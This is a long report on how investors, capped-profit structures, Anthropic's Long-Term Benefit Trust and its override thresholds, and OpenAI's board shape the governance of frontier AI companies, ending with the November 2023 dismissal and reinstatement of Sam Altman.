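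Many investors in AI companies have reasons to invest besides the return on their shares. Companies such as Microsoft may want early access to a technology, or a customer for their computing services. Weiss cites a survey of 79 corporate venture funds, which invest for large companies. Only 11% ranked financial aims above strategic ones. Deals that included corporate investors accounted for 89.7% of the money invested in generative AI start-ups in 2023, up to mid-October. A cap on share returns does not limit what such an investor earns by selling computing power to the same company.

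Weiss also argues that a cap could make investors less willing to pay for safety. Suppose an investor would already receive her maximum return if the company were sold today, and the managers want to spend a year on a safety feature. The feature will probably raise the company's value by preventing accidents and lawsuits, but it might fail and lower the value. She would share in the loss but not the gain, so she has a reason to object. An investor without a cap might support the plan. In 2019 nobody was close to a hundredfold return, so neither this problem nor the intended restraint would have had much effect.

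### Microsoft's money and computers

Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 and became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI. Brockman told Fortune that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license a technology, and would refuse if licensing it went against the mission. OpenAI also excluded AGI from its commercial licences. Formally, Microsoft had bought a capped share of profits and a commercial partnership, but no vote on the board.

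Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power. By 2024 it had committed more than $13 billion, and the Harvard chapter reports that a substantial part is believed to have been credits for its cloud services. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers. The capped-profit design did not protect against this informal leverage. The nonprofit could appoint and dismiss managers, but it could not replace the computers at short notice, and Microsoft's position helped Altman return after the board dismissed him in 2023.

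### Anthropic's first investors

Dario Amodei led the group that founded Anthropic in 2021. Press reports said they had left OpenAI because they were concerned about how it was balancing safety against profit. In May 2021 Tallinn led the company's Series A, its first large funding round, which raised $124 million. Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, also invested. In April 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and had promised to give away most of his fortune, led a Series B that raised $580 million.

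These were unusually large sums for a company with about 40 employees. Weiss compares them with the medians for American start-ups at the time, which were about $11 million for a Series A and $23 million for a Series B. Anthropic's rounds were roughly 11 and 25 times as large, and their lead investors were known for worrying about catastrophic risks from AI.

FTX supplied $500 million, most of the Series B, but according to Tallinn its shares carried no votes. Series A shares ordinarily carry votes, and he has described only FTX's shares as non-voting. But preferred stockholders, the class that usually includes outside investors, had little formal power. Under the certificate that Anthropic filed in May 2024, they would eventually elect one of five directors, and an independent trust would choose three.

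FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. FTX's Anthropic shares passed to the managers of the bankruptcy, who had to recover as much money as possible for customers and other creditors. They sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. The largest buyer was a company owned by Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund of Abu Dhabi.

Shares can pass to an owner who does not have the original investor's intentions. Anthropic accepted a very large investment from Bankman-Fried, who seemed to share its concerns, and within two years the ownership of that stake was being decided in bankruptcy proceedings. Because the shares were non-voting, neither his fraud nor the sale gave anyone a say in choosing Anthropic's directors. The same restriction would have left FTX with little formal power to push for safety if it had survived.

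More conventional investors arrived in 2023. The venture firm Spark Capital led a $450 million Series C in May, joined by Google, Salesforce and Zoom. In September, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion, and Anthropic made Amazon its main cloud provider. In October, Google agreed to invest up to $2 billion. Together, the two cloud companies had committed up to $6 billion, more than eight times what the first two rounds had raised. Britain's competition authority examined Google's investment and concluded in November 2024 that it had not given Google material influence over Anthropic. That legal test is narrower than the question of whether Anthropic's leaders consider Google's reaction before they make a decision.

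### Tallinn's doubts

Tallinn has since written that Anthropic's founders could easily have raised the same amount elsewhere, perhaps on better terms. In most of the alternative histories he imagines, venture funds finance Anthropic from the beginning, as they did several other companies founded by people who left OpenAI. He thinks the founders chose investors like him because they did not want venture funds' profit motive to strongly influence their early strategy. Such investors may also have helped the company recruit, though he is unsure.

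Tallinn's account partly answers the charge that he helped create another competitor in the race to build AGI. But if others would have supplied the money anyway, he also deserves little credit for investing it, as with Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. He accepts that it is fair to criticise people who fear AI for investing in it, but he does not think the world would obviously be better if he had declined.

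Tallinn also invests so that he can spend the proceeds on AI safety, which an investor could do without a vote or any contact with the founders. But shares in a private company are hard to sell, so if powerful AI arrives soon, much of the money may come too late to help. Tallinn agrees that his policy works less well in that case.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic because he did not want to signal approval of its plans and expected that owning shares would bias his judgement of the company. Tallinn took the worry about signalling seriously enough to discuss it with Yudkowsky and Soares at the time. An apparent endorsement can do harm even when the money makes no difference, because prospective employees and other investors may treat a well-known critic's participation as reassurance.

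### Money, votes and advice

An investor can vote, advise a company's leaders, threaten to withhold the next round of funding, or supply money the company could not otherwise get. How much the money matters depends on whether others would have supplied it anyway.

Suppose a company wants to raise $100 million and will not accept more, and a values-aligned investor offers $20 million. If other investors would together provide $130 million, the company raises $100 million with or without her, so her money adds nothing to its budget. If the others would provide only $90 million, she adds $10 million. She adds the full $20 million only if the others would provide $80 million or less.

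In the first case she still changes who owns the shares. She displaces $20 million from other investors, who might have pressed harder for profit and who may now put the money into a rival. The difference she makes then depends on what she does as a shareholder that they would not have done. An investor choosing between companies would also have to consider whether a smaller, less popular one could use the money better, though it would be less likely to reach the frontier.

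Voting power is easiest to buy early, when a modest sum buys a large fraction of the company. It shrinks whenever the company issues new shares to others.

Suppose an investor owns 10% of a company. In each of six later rounds, the company issues enough new shares to dilute every existing holder's stake by 20%, and she buys none of them. Her stake shrinks to 80% of its previous size each time, so she owns 8% after the first round and about 2.6% after the sixth (10% × 0.8⁶).

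The investor's shares may be worth far more than before, but other shareholders can now easily outvote her. To stay at 10%, she would have to buy a tenth of every new round. A tenth of Anthropic's Series C alone would have cost $45 million, and a tenth of everything the company had raised by mid-2026 would have cost about $14 billion. A promise in the company's certificate of incorporation can last longer than a percentage stake, provided the investor obtains it at the start and later investors cannot force its removal.

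The influence of an investor's advice does not depend on the size of their holding in the same way, as Tallinn's seat on DeepMind's board showed, but it lasts only while the company's leaders want to listen.

### Selling or staying to vote

In *Exit versus Voice* (2022), the economists Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales model the effects of two responses to a harmful company. "Exit" means selling shares or refusing to buy the company's products, and "voice" means influencing its decisions from inside, chiefly by voting. Each company in the model can cut its costs by harming others. Some investors are socially responsible, meaning they give at least a little weight to other people's welfare.

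When responsible investors sell, the share price falls, which gives the company a reason to behave better. But the lower price attracts investors who care only about money, and their purchases partly reverse the fall. A seller therefore gives up some profit without changing the company's conduct very much.

When each shareholder owns only a small part of many companies, a shareholder whose vote decides the matter bears only a tiny part of the cost of cleaner conduct, but the vote prevents all of the harm. Even someone who cares only slightly about others will vote against the harm if it is greater than the total cost of avoiding it. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales find that voice, such as voting, achieves the socially desirable outcome if most investors are socially responsible, while exit, such as selling shares, does not. If most investors are selfish, exit is more effective, though neither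 usually achieves the best outcome.

For AI companies, the result favours voting only where responsible investors have votes and are a majority of those voting. FTX had no votes at Anthropic, where Amazon and Google later held non-voting shares. OpenAI's investors could not elect the nonprofit's board. The model also assumes diversified investors, whereas a costly precaution may noticeably reduce the wealth of an AI company's founders and largest shareholders.

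Selling is also difficult, because an investor in a private company often must find a buyer whom the company will accept. If other investors are waiting to buy, the sale replaces a worried shareholder with a less worried one and does not affect the company's finances. Declining to invest in a new round puts more pressure on the company, because it may need the money.

### The threat to withhold the next round

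Venture funds usually give a start-up money in stages, and those who can provide more gain leverage as its cash runs down. The company may have other sources of money, but Weiss points out that other funders see an existing investor's refusal as a sign that something may be wrong. The existing investor can therefore demand a change of strategy without holding a majority of votes.

In Weiss's example, an ideal steward who cares only about society's interests controls a start-up. Adding a safety feature to the start-up's product would raise the product's net value to society by 10 units but make it less profitable. The start-up's investor threatens to withhold all further funding unless the start-up releases the product immediately, without the feature. Without that funding, the start-up would close, an outcome worth zero to society.

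| Value without the feature | Value with the feature | Steward's choice under the threat | Effect of the threat on society |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | close | none |
| −5 | 5 | close | loss of 5 |
| 5 | 15 | release without the feature | loss of 10 |

In the first case, the steward would have refused to release the product anyway. In the second, society loses a product that would have been safe enough with the feature. In the third, the steward gives in, because an imperfect product is better for society than none. Good intentions and full legal control do not prevent the loss, because the steward needs the investor's money.

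A values-aligned investor could use the same threat to demand the safety feature, but only if she were hard to replace and willing to let the company fail. If she joined because she thought the company would be safer than its rivals, she may not want to carry out the threat. Her refusal might also be a weaker warning to other investors, since those who care mainly about growth may take it as good news if she explains that the company is moving too fast.

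### Why venture funds make poor stewards

A venture fund invests money for others, including pension funds and university endowments. Its managers owe duties to those investors, who normally invest for a financial return. A manager who sacrificed much of that return for public safety would need their agreement, or an argument that caution would be profitable in the long run.

Funds also have a limited life, commonly about ten years with possible extensions, after which they are supposed to return the money. Weiss cites industry figures for American start-ups between 2011 and 2023, which took on average five to six years to go from their first venture investment to a sale, or five to eight years to a stock market listing. A two-year delay to test a system could be serious for a fund approaching its end, even if it is short compared with the history of the technology.

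Most start-ups fail, so funds that invest in them depend on a few very large successes. For example, a $100 million fund might put $5 million into each of 20 companies. If 15 return nothing, four return twice the investment and one returns 60 times the investment, the fund receives $340 million, of which $300 million comes from one company. If that company had capped returns at nine times the investment, it would have paid only $45 million, and the fund would have lost money, receiving $85 million in total. A cap of 100 times would not have reduced the payout.

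According to the Harvard chapter, this reliance on one or two "home runs" encourages funds to favour risky strategies. A fund can lose only what it invested, while the harm to the public can be far larger. The fund may still oppose a risk that could ruin its best company, but it has no financial reason to give full weight to harm to everyone else.

Venture investors who want to act as stewards may lack the power to do so in the most sought-after AI companies. *When Everyone Wants In* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, describes funding rounds in which founders scale back investors' vetoes. For example, an investor may be able to veto a sale only if it would return less than an agreed multiple of their investment. Founders with many willing backers have less need to accept an investor's conditions, whether for faster growth or more safety work.

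### Whether only profit-seekers can stay at the frontier

Some critics of company self-governance make a stronger argument, known as a selection argument because it concerns which companies survive. The most capable AI systems need enormous amounts of computing power, which only large technology companies and major investors can pay for, and these backers expect a return. If they believe a company will keep its best system off the market for the public's sake, they can fund a less hesitant rival. The cautious company must then act much like any other business or fall behind, whatever its founders want.

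This is a stronger version of McDonnell and Rozenshtein's point that companies competing for the same capital and engineers become more alike. OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft gives it some support.

Hart and Zingales had earlier described "amoral drift", in which a company with a social mission gradually comes to pursue only profit. According to the Harvard chapter, they trace this danger to the scattered shareholders of a listed company. Each shareholder knows that their own shares are unlikely to decide a takeover, so even those who dislike a bidder's methods may accept a good price. Managers who fear such a takeover put profit first.

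The Harvard chapter argues that AI companies can drift toward profit even without pressure from investors, because of "superstakeholders" such as employees paid in shares and suppliers who stand to share in future profit. OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year before employees sold shares in February 2024. Staff who stood to gain from such a sale could also leave together for a competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic limited investors' votes, but this does not remove the power that staff hold.

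The selection argument is more convincing over a long period than for a particular decision. Investors often fail to stop a company from making terrible choices, and FTX's backers did not prevent its collapse. A company with plenty of cash can afford a delay that would ruin a poorer one. Safety and profit also overlap, since customers want systems that behave reliably. The argument would be weaker if a frontier company gave up a lot of revenue for safety and could still raise its next round on good terms.

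Supporters of values-aligned investing reply that early money can still influence a company after the investor's stake has shrunk. Founders who do not need to promise quick growth can hire safety researchers first, and those researchers influence later hiring. The founders can also write a public mission into the certificate of incorporation before anyone has paid a high price for shares. Later investors then know the terms when they buy, and changing those terms may require the consent of people who joined because of them.

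This account fits what is known of Anthropic's early choices, but the investors' contribution is hard to separate from the founders' own wishes. The founders had left OpenAI over safety before Tallinn's round closed, and they chose him. If they would have hired the same people and written the same mission with a venture fund's money, his investment made little difference. Anthropic adopted its independent trust as part of the Series C, which a venture firm led, after conventional investors had joined. Either the aligned investors had helped make the arrangement normal by then, or conventional investors accepted it to own part of the company.

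## 2021–2025: Anthropic gives an independent trust power over its board

Anthropic's founders wanted the company to keep its public purpose even if later investors did not share it. They had made Anthropic a public benefit corporation, so its directors could lawfully put safety ahead of profit in a particular decision. But stockholders would still elect those directors, and only stockholders could remove or sue them. In 2023 the company gave part of the power to elect directors to the Long-Term Benefit Trust ("the Trust"), an independent body whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic.

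### The problem the founders described

In 2023, Anthropic said the Trust was needed because of externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over how it treats them, but the general public cannot. Anthropic expected AI to have unusually large effects on the public, from national security risks to economic disruption, and thought that laws and social norms had not caught up. It did not think that being a public benefit corporation was enough, because that status lets directors consider the public but gives them no incentive to do so.

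Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, said in TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* (2024) that the status provides "a flexibility, not a mandate". Directors may be free to delay a launch for more testing, but they are less likely to do so if the people who can dismiss them want the launch to go ahead.

The documents for Anthropic's Series A funding round in 2021, which Jaan Tallinn led, provided for a forerunner of the Trust, a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. Anthropic used the two years in between to revise the legal structure and look for members. Tallinn's group accepted the principle two years before Spark Capital, Google and Amazon invested, which gives some support to the claim that values-aligned investors can help set a company's terms before others arrive. However, there is no sign that the group asked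 for the committee, and Anthropic's lawyers credit the founders.

The founders also revised the purpose that the Trust would later protect. According to Willison (2026), a programmer who looked at the company's certificates of incorporation, the company promised in the first one to develop AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit.

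### How the Trust elects directors

At the close of the Series C round in 2023, Anthropic created a new kind of share, Class T, which only the Trust may hold. They have very little financial value, but they give the Trust the right to elect and remove some of the directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, outside lawyers who helped design the arrangement, describes a board of five. The Trust would elect one director at first, then two, and finally three, which is a majority.

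Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the newsletter AI Lab Watch, obtained the certificate from the State of Delaware and discussed it in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024). Under its terms, the Trust would gain its third seat on 24 May 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic raised that amount largely from Amazon and Google, so the Trust became entitled to a second seat in July 2024 and a third that November, two and a half years before the 2027 deadline.

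Linking the seats to fundraising meant the Trust's power would grow as outside investors put in more money. Anthropic said it also chose a gradual start because it thought a young company works best with few parties to consult, and because it wanted time to correct an untried design. The same 2023 amendment gave Series C and later investors a director of their own. Holders of ordinary voting shares, who include the founders, would elect the fifth director.

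Class T shares also entitle the Trust to advance notice of actions that could significantly change the company. For example, from July 2024 Anthropic had to give the Trust five calendar days' notice before selling or transferring stock that carried half or more of the votes. Stein-Perlman thought he would have preferred a 2% threshold, but he did not know how much trouble that would cause the company. Notice gives the trustees time to object or replace directors, but it is weaker than a veto.

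### The trustees and the law that binds them

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute; Kanika Bahl, who ran the development charity Evidence Action; Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who became chair; the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano; and Zach Robinson of the charity Effective Ventures US. Christiano had earlier advised Open Philanthropy when it gave money to OpenAI.

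Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. They must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive but do not need their approval. This keeps investors from filling the Trust with their allies. It also means that nobody outside the Trust can replace trustees who have become too friendly with the company, so the trustees' independence depends on whom they elect.

Morley and colleagues write that the trustees can request any information or resources reasonably suited to their task. Anthropic may refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid an expense far greater than the benefit to the Trust.

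The Trust takes an unusual legal form. In an ordinary trust, trustees look after property for particular people, who can go to court if the trustees misbehave. Delaware also allows a "purpose trust", which serves a purpose and has no such beneficiaries, so somebody else must have the right to enforce it. Anthropic has that right over the Trust, as do groups of stockholders who have held a large enough part of the company for long enough. The lawyers do not list the public among the enforcers, and the public also cannot enforce the duties of a public benefit corporation's directors.

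The trust's purpose is the same as Anthropic's, so trustees must make sure the company balances profit, the interests of people it affects and its mission. They have no instruction to put safety first in every conflict. Stockholders who thought the trustees had ignored profit entirely might therefore have grounds to sue.

### The supermajority override

Changes to the arrangement normally require agreement between the trustees and either the stockholders or, until the Trust has the power to elect a majority of the board, the directors. However, stockholders with a very large majority of the votes can use a supermajority override to change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent.

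Anthropic announced the override in 2023 without giving the percentages, which Stein-Perlman found in the certificate in 2024. Stockholders could meet the threshold in either of two ways. Both became harder in November 2025, a year after the Trust gained the right to its third seat.

| Period | Agreement of separate groups | Or one combined vote |
|---|---|---|
| Before November 2025 | More than half of the founders' voting shares, of the Series A shares and of the other voting preferred shares | 75% of all votes |
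| From November 2025 | 75% of the founders' voting shares, 50% of the Series A shares and 75% of the other voting preferred shares | 85% of all votes |

Neither the Trust's own shares nor investors' non-voting shares count towards the combined vote. Israel told TIME that Amazon and Google could not force a change because neither held voting shares. The Series B shares that FTX had bought were also non-voting.

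The first route needs the founders' agreement, while the combined vote can succeed without them only if they hold few enough votes. If the founders had 20%, for example, everyone else together could reach 75% but not 85%. Stein-Perlman tried to establish who held the votes but found too little public information to tell. Depending on how the votes were divided, the override may have protected the founders from the Trust at least as much as it protected outside investors.

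The Series A investors also have a separate say under the first route. This right does not shrink as their percentage stake falls, which is rare for early backers. But the combined vote bypasses it, so the investors cannot use it to save the Trust if enough other stockholders want to end it.

Under the certificate, a change to the Trust's shares also needs the support of at least 75% of the directors. On a board of five, that means four directors, so two could block the change. Once the Trust had elected two directors who would defend it, stockholders would have struggled to use the override through the certificate. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of stockholders acting without the trustees' consent. Stein-Perlman suggested that Anthropic might have meant the unpublished Trust Agreement instead, and he could not rule out that it gave stockholders an easier way to use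 the override.

Anthropic included the override because the Trust was an experiment, and people rarely get such a design right the first time. Trustees might use their power badly or refuse to correct a flaw, and stockholders would need a remedy. The thresholds rise because the company expects to need fewer changes as it learns from experience, and expects losing the Trust to do more harm as its technology becomes more powerful.

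In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) study mission guardians, people whom investors did not choose but who may put a company's mission ahead of investors' returns. They think the harm such guardians did elsewhere can also explain why Anthropic adopted what they call a "kill switch". Fried expects it to work mainly as a threat. He told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that guardians do not want to lose their positions and will back off if investors strongly object. He thinks this makes the arrangement workable but accepts that it is untested.

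### Whether the override leaves the Trust powerless

Stein-Perlman had described the same mechanism as a reason for alarm two years earlier, in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024). He argued that stockholders could control the Trust without ever using the override, because trustees would avoid anything that might provoke them. He and Fried largely agree about how the threat would work, but they disagree about whether trustees should be able to act when investors strongly object, which is when the public may need the trustees most.

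Anthropic often cited the Trust as evidence that it would put safety above profit, but it had not published the Trust Agreement or, at the time, the voting thresholds. He also suspected that the terms were weak, because he could not see a serious drawback to publishing strong ones. He objected that outsiders could not tell how much power the Trust had, but he did not claim that it should have as much as possible.

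One reader replied that "powerless" was a large overstatement, since a body with limited powers still has powers. The reader compared the Trust to an American president, who can veto a law even though Congress can override the veto. The reader would have called the Trust powerless only if investors could easily stop it from doing its main job, for instance with a simple majority, and put the chance of that below 5%. Another reader answered that a president's veto is effectively useless when the opposing party holds a disciplined supermajority. The dispute depends on how the votes are distributed, because a threshold of 85% is a strong protection if they are spread among people who disagree, but a weak one if a small group that thinks alike holds nearly all of them.

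A third reply suggested that Anthropic may have had an innocent reason for keeping the terms secret, fearing that they would look too strong and that potential investors and staff would worry about a sudden upheaval. Readers pointed out that large investors had presumably seen the terms already, and that Anthropic sometimes boasted of the Trust's independence. One reader objected more generally that few governance structures work well and that outsiders should expect little from this one until they see evidence. That seems a fair starting point for a design without precedent, although it applies equally to ordinary boards.

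Stein-Perlman softened his view after he read the certificate, and tentatively came to think that the override thresholds were very reasonable. He had also feared that the stockholders' right to "enforce" the Trust secretly let them control it. Someone independent of Anthropic told him that such rights are normal in Delaware and matter only if trustees break the rules. He found this reassuring but had not verified it. He still wanted the company to publish the Trust Agreement, or to let an outsider he trusted read it and report any serious concerns, and to announce important changes promptly.

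### The record to the end of 2025

Vox reported in 2023 that the Trust would elect a fifth director that autumn, but Anthropic did not announce the Trust's first choice, Jay Kreps, until late May 2024. Kreps was the chief executive of the data company Confluent. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, left the board at the same time, so it still had four members: Kreps, Dario Amodei, his sister and co-founder Daniela Amodei, and Yasmin Razavi.

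The announcement came soon after Stein-Perlman published his criticism. Some readers suspected that Anthropic had rushed the announcement, but he thought the timing was probably a coincidence. He was more concerned that the board had lost Muehlhauser without gaining another director who specialised in AI safety. He had a weak impression that Open Philanthropy could have filled the seat until the Trust did. If so, Open Philanthropy gave up a seat on a leading AI company's board for the second time in about three years.

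By then the Trust had vacancies of its own. Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left in April 2024 to lead AI safety at the US government's new AI Safety Institute. Their departures cost the Trust two of its five members, including its only technical safety researcher. The remaining trustees had not replaced either when the Trust's next two board seats were about to become available.

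The Trust later appointed Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a research group in Washington. He joined Shah, Bahl and Robinson, so the Trust ended 2025 with four members. None had Christiano's background in technical safety research. Bahl and Robinson finished their terms in January 2026, when the Trust announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court. Kingston, a business ethics professor, later observed that the trustees seemed better placed to judge foreign policy and economic disruption than a loss of control over AI.

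The Trust was also slow to use its right to elect a majority of the board, which it had from November 2024. In Anthropic's announcement of Cuéllar's appointment (2026), Shah credited the departing trustees with helping to appoint Kreps and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix. That made two directors in a little over two years, both of whom had led technology companies. Neither was known mainly for work on AI risk.

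Control of the third seat is less clear. Stein-Perlman believed, from his reading of the certificate, that control of Daniela Amodei's seat passed to the Trust in November 2024 and that the Trust left her in it. If he is right, the Trust had formal control of a majority at the end of 2025, but one of its three directors was a founder and the company's president. In April 2026, Anthropic first announced that Trust-appointed directors formed a majority.

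No public case up to the end of 2025 shows the Trust changing a decision about a model, a contract or a safety policy. The trustees may have done so privately, and Anthropic says that they advise the board and management. jeanne-s (2026), a blogger who studied the governance of OpenAI and Anthropic, found no mention of the Trust in Anthropic's statements about a later dispute with the US Department of War, though a search of company statements could easily miss private advice. The Trust's known actions are choosing directors and new trustees. There is no public instance of it dismissing a director or of stockholders threatening it with the override.

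### What the Trust could do on the day of a release

Suppose that at the end of 2025, three days before Anthropic planned to release a new model, the trustees concluded that it was too dangerous.

They would probably have known about the danger. Under its responsible scaling policy, a published plan that ties safeguards to how dangerous its models become, Anthropic promised to share test results promptly with the board and the Trust. A designated staff member also had to report to both every quarter and point out any failures to follow the policy.

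But the trustees could neither order Anthropic to stop the release nor dismiss Dario Amodei. The company's 2026 prospectus still gives them no direct power to dismiss him, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. They could ask the directors to meet before Thursday, and a majority of the board could then tell Amodei to wait, or replace him if he refused.

The directors would have to decide for themselves. Directors elected by the Trust are not the trustees' delegates, and they also owe duties to Anthropic's stockholders. Israel gave this as one reason why Anthropic could not have a sudden dismissal like the one at OpenAI in November 2023. The same arrangement that reassured investors therefore also limited the Trust. The directors could still legally have delayed the model for the public's benefit.

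If the directors refused, the trustees could remove those in the Trust's seats and elect others. They would need to find people willing to join a board during a crisis and vote against its chief executive within days. Even with Kreps and Hastings on their side, they would have needed a third vote. If Stein-Perlman is right about the seats, the surest way to get one would have been to replace Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister.

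The Trust could still act after Thursday. Anthropic runs its main models on computers it controls or rents, so a new board could withdraw a model from customers, although it could not undo harm already done. The trustees could also resign in protest, which would warn the public but leave the decision to others.

The Trust has more influence in the months or years before a dispute, when it can choose directors who understand the risks and are prepared to refuse a launch. A chief executive who expects a refusal may never propose the launch. Anthropic designed the Trust with this slower influence in mind. The company hoped trustees would make sure that leaders had reasons to test models carefully and protect them from theft, and it did not expect trustees to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy.

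Good directors might still feel unable to refuse a harmful deal if the company were short of money. Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, a research group, told TIME that Anthropic's overwhelming priority was to keep up with the most advanced companies. If it ran out of cash, he thought, the board might have to accept harmful terms from a large technology company or let Anthropic fail. A director elected by the Trust to protect the mission could vote for those terms in good conscience, believing that Anthropic could not pursue its mission if it failed.

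## November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive and is replaced

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit controlled its capped-profit company, and no investor could vote them out. On a Friday in November 2023, two months after Anthropic announced its Trust, four of the six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive. By the following Wednesday they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four had agreed to leave the board. Anthropic's trustees, by comparison, have never publicly dismissed anyone.

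### The five days

On the morning of 17 November, three of OpenAI's six directors worked at the company: Altman, the board's chair Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were outsiders: Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive; and Tasha McCauley, a management scientist at RAND. Fried and Reiter, who reconstruct the events from press reports, conclude that the directors' only obligation appears to have been to carry out the nonprofit's mission.

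At noon Altman joined a video call with all the directors except Brockman. They told him he had lost his job and his board seat. In a public statement, the board wrote that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work. It gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft, which held 49% of the for-profit company, heard the news moments before the public.

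Microsoft publicly supported Murati but privately pressed the directors to take Altman back. Thrive Capital, a venture firm, led other investors in the same effort, and OpenAI's senior managers negotiated with the board alongside Altman. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One director replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission.

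In sworn testimony in October 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever identified that director as Toner. Part of his testimony is online as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He remembered her putting the point even more bluntly. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but in November 2023 his own answer was "definitely" no.

The directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge of both companies. Sutskever did not know which side had proposed it. He was very unhappy about it, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. Anthropic's leaders raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately. This account is one participant's recollection from two years later.

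On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming company Twitch. The four directors told staff that removing Altman was the only way to defend the mission. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, and assured OpenAI's other employees they could have jobs too.

On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

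The board gave way on Wednesday 22 November and agreed to reinstate Altman as chief executive, though he did not rejoin the board until March 2024. D'Angelo kept his seat and was joined by Bret Taylor, a software executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat on the board, which it gave up later in 2024 amid concerns about competition law.

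### The evidence about Altman's candour

The dismissal began with Sutskever, who told the three outside directors of his concerns about Altman. They asked him for supporting material, and he sent them a 52-page memo. He wrote at the start of it that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and set them against one another. Sutskever thought the directors should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman, who he thought would find a way to stop the discussions. He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

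According to a Reuters report of his trial testimony in May 2026, Sutskever had spent about a year gathering evidence and had talked with Murati "for a long time" about removing Altman. He said in his deposition that he had waited because he thought a dismissal was impossible while most of the directors were obviously friendly with Altman, and that a series of departures from the board had changed that.

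Much of the memo was second-hand. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever wrote, for example, that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, and he did not ask that executive about it. He also accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether Kwon thought GPT-4 Turbo, a new model, should go through an internal safety review. Sutskever did not speak to Kwon either. When a lawyer asked why he had not approached the people he named, he said it had not occurred to him.

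He said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is in such matters. He was criticizing his method, but he did not withdraw the accusations. He also had at least one complaint of his own, that Altman had told him and a fellow researcher conflicting things about how the company would be run.

In recorded testimony that the court heard in May 2026, Murati said that Altman had sometimes deceived her. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her concern that he said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She had signed the letter calling for his return, so she evidently did not think her complaints justified losing the company, but she repeated them under oath.

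The outside directors had reasons that did not depend on Murati. Toner testified that the dismissal resulted from a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight, rather than from any single act, according to Fortune (2026). Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial that she had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. McCauley said the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. She also doubted that the nonprofit was really overseeing the company, at a time when she expected the safety stakes to become much higher.

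Four witnesses described Altman as untruthful or misleading, but their accounts were not all independent. Sutskever relied on Murati, and the outside directors began their discussions after hearing from Sutskever. Several also had interests in the matter. Sutskever and Murati now run companies that compete with OpenAI, though Sutskever still owned a stake in OpenAI and so had a financial reason to protect it. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) explains that Musk's lawyers used the testimony to attack Altman's credibility.

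Altman rejected the accusations. When Musk's lawyer asked if he was honest, he said "I believe so", then changed his answer to yes, according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*. He accepted that people had called him deceptive. When told that the four had testified against him, he said he did not know what they had said but disagreed with it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he also denied fostering a "toxic culture of lying". The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not have to decide whose testimony to believe.

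Soon after Taylor and Summers joined the board, they hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the full report. The firm found that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because they were worried about product safety or the pace of development. It concluded that they had the authority to dismiss him, but that his conduct did not require it. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but he was too removed from the investigation to judge its integrity. Taylor and Summers owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back, and outsiders cannot check the summary against the evidence.

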